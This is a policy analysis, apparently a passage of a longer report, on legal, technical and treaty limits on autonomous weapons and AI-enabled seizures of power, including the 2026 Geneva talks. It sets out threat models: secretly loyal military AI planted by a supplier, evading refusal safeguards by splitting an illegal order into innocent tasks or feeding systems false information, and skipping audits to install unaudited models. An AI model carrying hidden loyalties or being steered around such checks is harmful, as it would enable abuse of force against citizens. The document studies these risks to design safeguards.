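The Senate's rules cover how weapons work, while older laws limit what the armed forces may do at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use "any part" of the armed services to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Because the Act punishes whoever misuses the force, it should apply whether they send soldiers or drones.

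Other laws are less clear because they were written with soldiers in mind. Section 275 of title 10 requires the defence secretary to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the armed services in searches, seizures and arrests. A soldier who steers a drone through a suspect's house is surely participating, but it is harder to say who participates when drones search a whole city by themselves. Another law forbids officials to station "troops or armed men" at polling places, and a government lawyer could argue that an armed drone is neither. A judge might reject this argument, but perhaps not until after the election.

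Congress could fix the wording with one sentence, but the exceptions are a bigger problem. The Insurrection Act lets the president use the military against a rebellion, or when he considers it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, and judges have given him wide discretion to decide when these conditions are met. The Posse Comitatus Act also doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, or civilian agencies such as Customs and Border Protection. Police can also use machines to apply force. In 2016, Dallas officers killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The constitutional ban on excessive force applies to police whatever weapon they use.

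Courts have enforced these limits, but slowly. In September 2025, almost three months after troops arrived in Los Angeles, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the Trump administration's use of them had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. The government appealed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued. The effect of these rulings depended on officers and officials being willing to obey them.

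### Germany and China

Germany's constitution gives parliament more power over domestic deployments than the US Congress has. The armed forces may act at home only in situations the constitution names, such as helping the police against organised, armed rebels. Even then, they must stop if either house of parliament demands it. To end a deployment under the Insurrection Act against the president's will, Congress would have to pass a law over his veto.

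Germany's parliament must approve armed missions abroad. But the 2005 law on such missions defines them by soldiers' involvement in armed operations, so a government might claim that a mission carried out entirely by machines needs no vote. German soldiers must also refuse an order if obeying it would be a crime, a duty that has no equivalent for drones.

In China the armed forces belong to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands both the army and the People's Armed Police, which deals with unrest, and no independent court or legislature can overrule him. China's strict rules about who controls force protect the leader from his officers but give citizens no protection against him. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. A leader who trusts his generals so little has reason to want automated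 forces, but also to worry about the people who program them.

### Machines that follow the law

These laws work through people, so one proposal is to make the machines obey them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, even when the person in charge orders them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey their owner even when that means breaking the law. The law could impose duties on AI agents without granting them any rights.

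Building refusal into automated weapons would mainly stop a ruler from using them for plainly illegal acts, such as shooting peaceful protesters. Developers would have to train the systems and prove that they work, and the government would have to agree to buy weapons that might refuse its orders. Under NSPM-11, no company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. Refusals that the government approved in advance seem compatible with this rule, but a supplier that added its own without approval would risk losing its contracts.

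A machine designed to refuse illegal orders would also refuse many legal ones by mistake. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and the machine refuses 99% of illegal orders and 1% of legal ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 10,000, so only about 1% of its refusals would be justified. Commanders would soon demand an override, which someone plotting to seize power could also use. Engineers could reduce mistaken refusals by limiting refusals to a few extreme acts.

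A ruler could also hide the crime by splitting it into innocent-looking tasks. He might ask one system to find the addresses of opposition leaders, another to plan delivery routes and a third to fly packages along them. Or he could give the systems false information, for example that armed terrorists had taken over parliament.

### Several suppliers

If one company supplies all of an army's AI, a single hacked update or a secret loyalty built into its models could affect every weapon that uses them. NSPM-11 tells defence and intelligence agencies to buy models from several companies, mostly to get better technology and avoid depending on one supplier, but this would also limit the damage from a corrupt supplier.

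Adding suppliers increases the chance that one of them is corrupt. If each has a 5% chance of building a hidden loyalty into its systems, the chance that at least one of three does is 14% (1 − 0.95³). Each would control a third of the force, well above the loyal tenth that Davidson thinks could be enough if everyone else stayed passive. Using several suppliers therefore helps much more if the other companies' machines, or human soldiers, would defend the government.

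The Pentagon would have to pay for duplicate systems and make them work together, which went badly in Project Kahuna. A single program that directs every company's drones, like the Orchestrator that the Pentagon is now testing, could make them work together. But anyone who corrupted that program could misdirect the whole fleet, however many companies had built the drones. The suppliers may also all build on the same language model without the army noticing that they share its flaws.

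### Splitting authority among offices

No single person should be able to order armed machines onto the streets. A government could require approval from several officials who answer to different institutions, such as a general, a judge and a legislator. This would prevent a sudden takeover by one leader, if the weapons themselves checked for the approvals and the officials were willing to refuse.

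Suppose that each of three officials has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. If all three must approve, an illegal order has less than a 1% chance of approval, but there is a 27% chance that at least one official can't be reached. If any two are enough, the chance that too few can be reached falls to about 3%, but the chance of approving an illegal order rises to about 10%. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If the president chose all three for their loyalty, they might all approve almost any order.

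American policy is moving towards fewer and faster decisions, partly for good reasons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to top leadership. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would buy drones and use them. In September, Hegseth ordered lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. This makes sense when troops need protection from drones, but it puts the burden of justification on the person who refuses.

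Waivers can also undo a division of authority. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, lets one official waive its limits on AI. It would be safer to require as many signatures for a waiver as for the original decision.

### Auditing for secret loyalties

Auditors could catch an executive or foreign spy who had made military AI secretly loyal to himself. They do much better when they can study a model's training data and internal workings, so the supplier would have to give them access to its most valuable files, and the government would have to give them security clearances.

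Auditors would also have to check that the army installs the model they examined. A computer can reduce any file to a short code, called a hash, that changes if the file does. The auditors could publish the hash of the approved model, and each weapon could block any file with a different hash. Every update would need a new audit, though, and in a war engineers may send updates every few weeks. If the army skipped audits to avoid fighting with old software, a plotter would have an obvious way to install an unaudited model.

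A president might openly demand that robots obey him above everyone else, as in Forethought's scenario of a rushed military build-up. If the contract required this, auditors checking the robots against it would find no violation. Auditors therefore need a public standard to test against, such as a rule that no military AI may put any person's orders above the law. They also shouldn't work for the person to whom the machines may be loyal.

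### Records that are hard to alter

After an illegal attack, a government may delete the order or claim that the software made a mistake. A tamper-evident record makes this harder. Each entry *mᵢ* gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the previous entry:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *mᵢ*).

If someone changes an old entry, its hash and every later one no longer match the originals. A court that holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the change without having seen the secret entries.

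Drones are often destroyed along with their logs, so the order is best recorded before launch. Engineers could design a weapon that arms itself only after a computer outside the army confirms that it has received the record. The army would need a way to use its weapons if that computer failed, but each such use could require an explanation afterward.

Such records can show who authorised an attack, but not whether the stated reason for it was true. They may deter officers who expect to face a court one day, but a dictator who expects to stay in power has little to fear from them. He could also stop sending entries, though the gap would at least alert anyone watching the record. The Senate bill would require records of how weapons select targets, but the Arms Control Association's account doesn't mention a copy kept outside the Pentagon.

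### Access for legislatures and courts

Legislators and judges can't stop an abuse they don't know about. Regular access to contracts, test results and the rules built into military AI systems would help them spot a dangerous chain of command before those systems enter service. This oversight works slowly, so it would be most useful against a leader who gains control gradually. It would also require the executive to share secrets with its opponents, who would have to keep them.

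Legislatures would also need their own experts. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and it gets much of its information about a weapon from the department that wants to buy it. Forethought suggests giving several parts of government access to the best AI, so that the executive doesn't have much better advice than the people overseeing it. But a legislature whose majority supports the president may ignore what it learns.

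Judges of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can see secret evidence, but they usually hear only from the government. A similar court for autonomous weapons would need the power to block deployments and an independent lawyer to argue against the government.

### Who decides which orders are lawful?

All these safeguards depend on somebody knowing which orders are lawful, and people disagree about that in a constitutional crisis. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", but doesn't specify who decides whether an objective is lawful. Trump's February 2025 executive order makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. If engineers built that rule into drones, a president could make almost any order count as lawful by having his attorney general approve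 it.

Courts are more independent, but a coup can succeed before they rule. A legislature can act within hours, as South Korea's did, but a faction of legislators might be behind the coup. If the AI decided for itself, the company that trained it would have great influence over who governs.

A better answer may be to bar everyone from using automated force at home while the country's institutions disagree. For example, armed drones could need a permit to operate inside the country, and the permit could expire after 24 hours unless parliament renewed it. In Seoul, 151 lawmakers had to get into the chamber to end martial law, so President Yoon would have gained by keeping them out. With an expiring permit, he would have needed 151 votes to keep his drones flying beyond the first day, so keeping lawmakers out would have grounded them.

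A day is still long enough to arrest or kill many people, so the most dangerous acts, such as sending machines into parliament, would need approval in advance. The rule could also leave a country defenceless, because rebels who scattered the lawmakers would ground the drones that might have stopped them. If the law made an exception for rebellions, a president could invent a rebellion to use it. Keeping enough human soldiers to defend the capital would reduce this danger, and with the drones grounded, the president would again have to persuade those soldiers to follow him.

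A ruler who can change the software can remove any of these rules. Changes could require signatures from several institutions and a public waiting period of, say, sixty days. Yoon's attempt at martial law lasted six hours, so an update would have come too late to help him. An elected leader who spent years filling the courts and legislature with loyalists could wait the sixty days, and might have appointed everyone who had to sign.

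People with physical control of the drones could eventually replace the chips that check the signatures. This would take time and many skilled technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Secure hardware is therefore useful even if it delays them by only a few weeks.

If the president, the legislature and the courts seize power together, no rule that they enforce can stop them. Germany's constitution gives citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. That right would protect them much less against a large force of obedient machines. A country could limit how many armed autonomous weapons it keeps at home, and store their ammunition elsewhere under separate guard. Leaders could break these limits too, but they would first have to build or move thousands of weapons, which is harder to hide than a change in software.

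## Can states agree on limits to autonomous weapons?

A government may be reluctant to limit its own autonomous weapons if its rivals accept no limits, which is one reason to seek a treaty. States have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to write a set of rules by 2028, but did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. States add a separate protocol to it for each kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The Convention has 128 parties, but each protocol binds only the states that join it.

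The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) calls this a "de facto veto" and notes that the parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

Russia has also used the rule in disputes about procedure. At the 2024 annual meeting, it would accept the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Before the 2026 conference, it fought to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine there, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

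A group of government experts reached consensus on "elements" of a possible agreement on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of meetings over three years. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes their definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

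Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition excludes attacks in which a person chooses the specific target, but only if that person also decides when the attack happens.

### What the November conference decided

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of its final document. The expert group must now write an instrument explaining how international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. In 2028 the group will recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

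The previous mandate asked only for elements, so this is progress. But some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The outcome combined parts of rival proposals:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
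| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The group's 2028 report also needs consensus, so any state can still block a recommendation for a binding protocol. The conference could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, and the parties never formally reviewed how the existing protocols are working. Anews, a Turkish outlet, reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

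The UN General Assembly can decide by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the Convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

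The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" could also be a voluntary document. Around 100 states supported binding rules at the November conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters.

### What the main military powers want

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

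Russia went further at a preparatory meeting in September, where its delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control these weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Russia wants the discussions to stay within the Convention, where it has a veto.

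China abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, since it favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured". In 2022 China described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China very little.

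Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites The Guardian. Ukraine can take this position while depending on drones to defend itself because a protocol is years away at best, and it could still decide not to join after seeing the text.

### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately foresee or control, ban those that attack people directly, and restrict all others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has a similar plan. Together with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, it asked the conference for a one-year deadline to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

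An autonomous drone that attacks radars could remain legal under this plan. Its users might have to limit it to one kind of target, a small area and an hour of flight, and be able to shut it down. An autonomous drone that attacks soldiers would be illegal even if it worked well. Software can recognise a tank by its shape, and tanks are almost always military, but a person's shape reveals much less. The software would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer carrying a tool, and detect when a wounded soldier has stopped fighting or a soldier is trying to surrender.

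Armies have strong reasons to resist a ban on autonomous attacks against people. Most of the casualties that Ukraine attributes to drones are soldiers, so the ban would rule out one of the most useful applications of autonomous weapons. Under the ban, drones that attack vehicles would still kill the people inside.

Before their final session, the experts had drafted rules close to some of these. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited using autonomous weapons if their effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It advised states to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. It also advised them to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and to review any modification that affected how a weapon chose targets.

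The September text still calls for human control, suitable limits on targets, time and area, and a way to deactivate weapons where feasible. But the ICRC says the ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped despite wide support. France's delegate said the missing elements included limits on changing missions and reviews of modified weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which also no longer mentions predictability, reliability and traceability. The American delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on when to review modifications.

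### Is existing law enough?

Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. An army that released a drone in a busy city would break that law if the drone couldn't tell a bus from a troop carrier. The American and Russian argument that existing law is enough is therefore right about the worst cases.

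The laws of war require armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but they don't specify how large an area an autonomous weapon may search, or for how long. One army could have a person approve every strike while another gives its drones a hundred square kilometres to search for a day, and both could claim that they took feasible precautions. Austria's delegate warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

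Voluntary guidance could answer such questions too, and governments could update it faster than a protocol, which helps when engineers change a drone's software every few weeks. But governments could ignore the guidance during a war, when they would most want to. If the same rules were in a protocol, ignoring them could at least break the law.

### What could inspectors check?

Nuclear arms control often relied on what inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

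No comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for studying a model's internal workings can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if they did, an army could show inspectors a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack, then install different software after the inspection.

It may also be unclear what to inspect. An earlier draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, whereas the adopted text only requires the parts to operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a military network, one sensor may spot a target, software elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it. The parts can change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to tell beforehand which ones make up the autonomous weapon.

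The use of banned weapons is easier to detect than their possession. Suppose each illegal attack has a one in a thousand chance of leaving proof, such as a drone that crashes with its log intact. After 3,000 attacks, the chance that at least one has left proof is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. An army could hide a few illegal attacks, but it would struggle to hide a long campaign. The real chance per attack could be much lower, since even a captured drone is rarely proof of what it did.

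Inspectors could also check some physical features, such as whether a weapon has a receiver for a stop command. States that reject inspections could start by exchanging information about how they test and control their weapons, which the United States itself suggested in September. An agreement can lapse even if inspectors can check the weapons it covers. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

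### Blinding lasers and poison gas

In 1995 the Convention's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made regular use of them. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026. It has no inspectors, but no army is known to have adopted such lasers as a standard weapon since the ban. The general law of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering, but states disagreed about whether that covered deliberate blinding until the protocol settled the question.

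A ban on gas shells failed in the First World War. In 1899 several European powers had promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, and gas killed roughly 90,000 people during the war.

The ban on blinding lasers was easier to keep than the ban on poison gas because armies gave up little. They could still use lasers to guide bombs and measure distances, and they had other ways to disable soldiers. In 1915, generals turned to gas because they were desperate for anything that might break the stalemate in the trenches. Autonomy is tempting in a similar way, since it lets drones keep fighting despite jamming.

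A treaty on autonomous weapons could also have a loophole in its wording, as the gas ban did. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when no human intervenes, an army could have an operator press a button for every target without looking at the screen. To prevent this, a treaty would have to define what operators must know and how much time they must have to decide.

An agreement can sometimes survive a rival's cheating. In the Second World War, the main powers had large stocks of gas but largely refrained from using it against one another on the battlefield, partly because each expected retaliation. The same fear might deter states from attacking cities with autonomous weapons, since both sides have much to lose. It would probably be a weaker deterrent at the front, where an army may gain more from its own autonomous drones than it loses to the enemy's.

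States may also leave a treaty openly if a dangerous neighbour never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia, which isn't a party.

The mine treaty is nevertheless a model for states that want to avoid the consensus rule. Its supporters negotiated it outside the Convention, without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could be much stronger than one that requires consensus, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. It might still influence them by making some weapons harder to sell or justify publicly.

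### What a ruler could still do at home

A protocol under the Convention would probably not apply if a president sent autonomous drones against a crowd in his own capital, because the Convention deals with armed conflict. In 2001 its parties extended it to civil wars for states that accept the change, but explicitly excluded riots and other isolated or sporadic violence. The experts' September text is equally narrow, because it refers only to humanitarian law, whereas an earlier version referred to all international law. A protocol on autonomous weapons would also not cover drones that people steer, such as the quadcopters over Port-au-Prince.

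Human rights law covers part of this gap. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing in peace and war. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said states should not put autonomous weapons into operation unless they have established that using them respects the right to life. In General Comment No. 37 (2020), the committee added that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly.

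Massacring protesters with drones is therefore already illegal in most countries, even if the talks in Geneva produce no treaty. But the committee can't send inspectors or compel a government to obey, and its interpretations are not formally binding. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Citizens mostly have to rely on their own courts, which a ruler seizing power would try to control.

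Neither humanitarian law nor human rights law sets a minimum number of people who must command an armed force. The experts want a responsible human chain of command, but a dictator and a handful of loyal officers could form one. A rule that a person must approve each attack would not require many people either. If each approval took a minute, 167 operators could approve 10,000 attacks in an hour. The rule would hinder someone plotting alone much more than it would hinder a ruler.

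A ban on owning certain weapons would do more to restrain a ruler who might use them at home than a rule about using them in war. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, so they can't lawfully stockpile them for domestic use. A similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make it illegal for a ruler to stockpile them for use against protesters. Governments might demand an exception for the police, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement.

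The experts have moved away from banning ownership. Their December 2025 draft would have barred states from making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully under humanitarian law, but would still have allowed those with a lawful use in war. According to Human Rights Watch, the September text no longer mentions design or development. If the new instrument also regulates only how armies use these weapons in war, a ruler could legally build a force of them for defence against foreign enemies and keep it near the capital.
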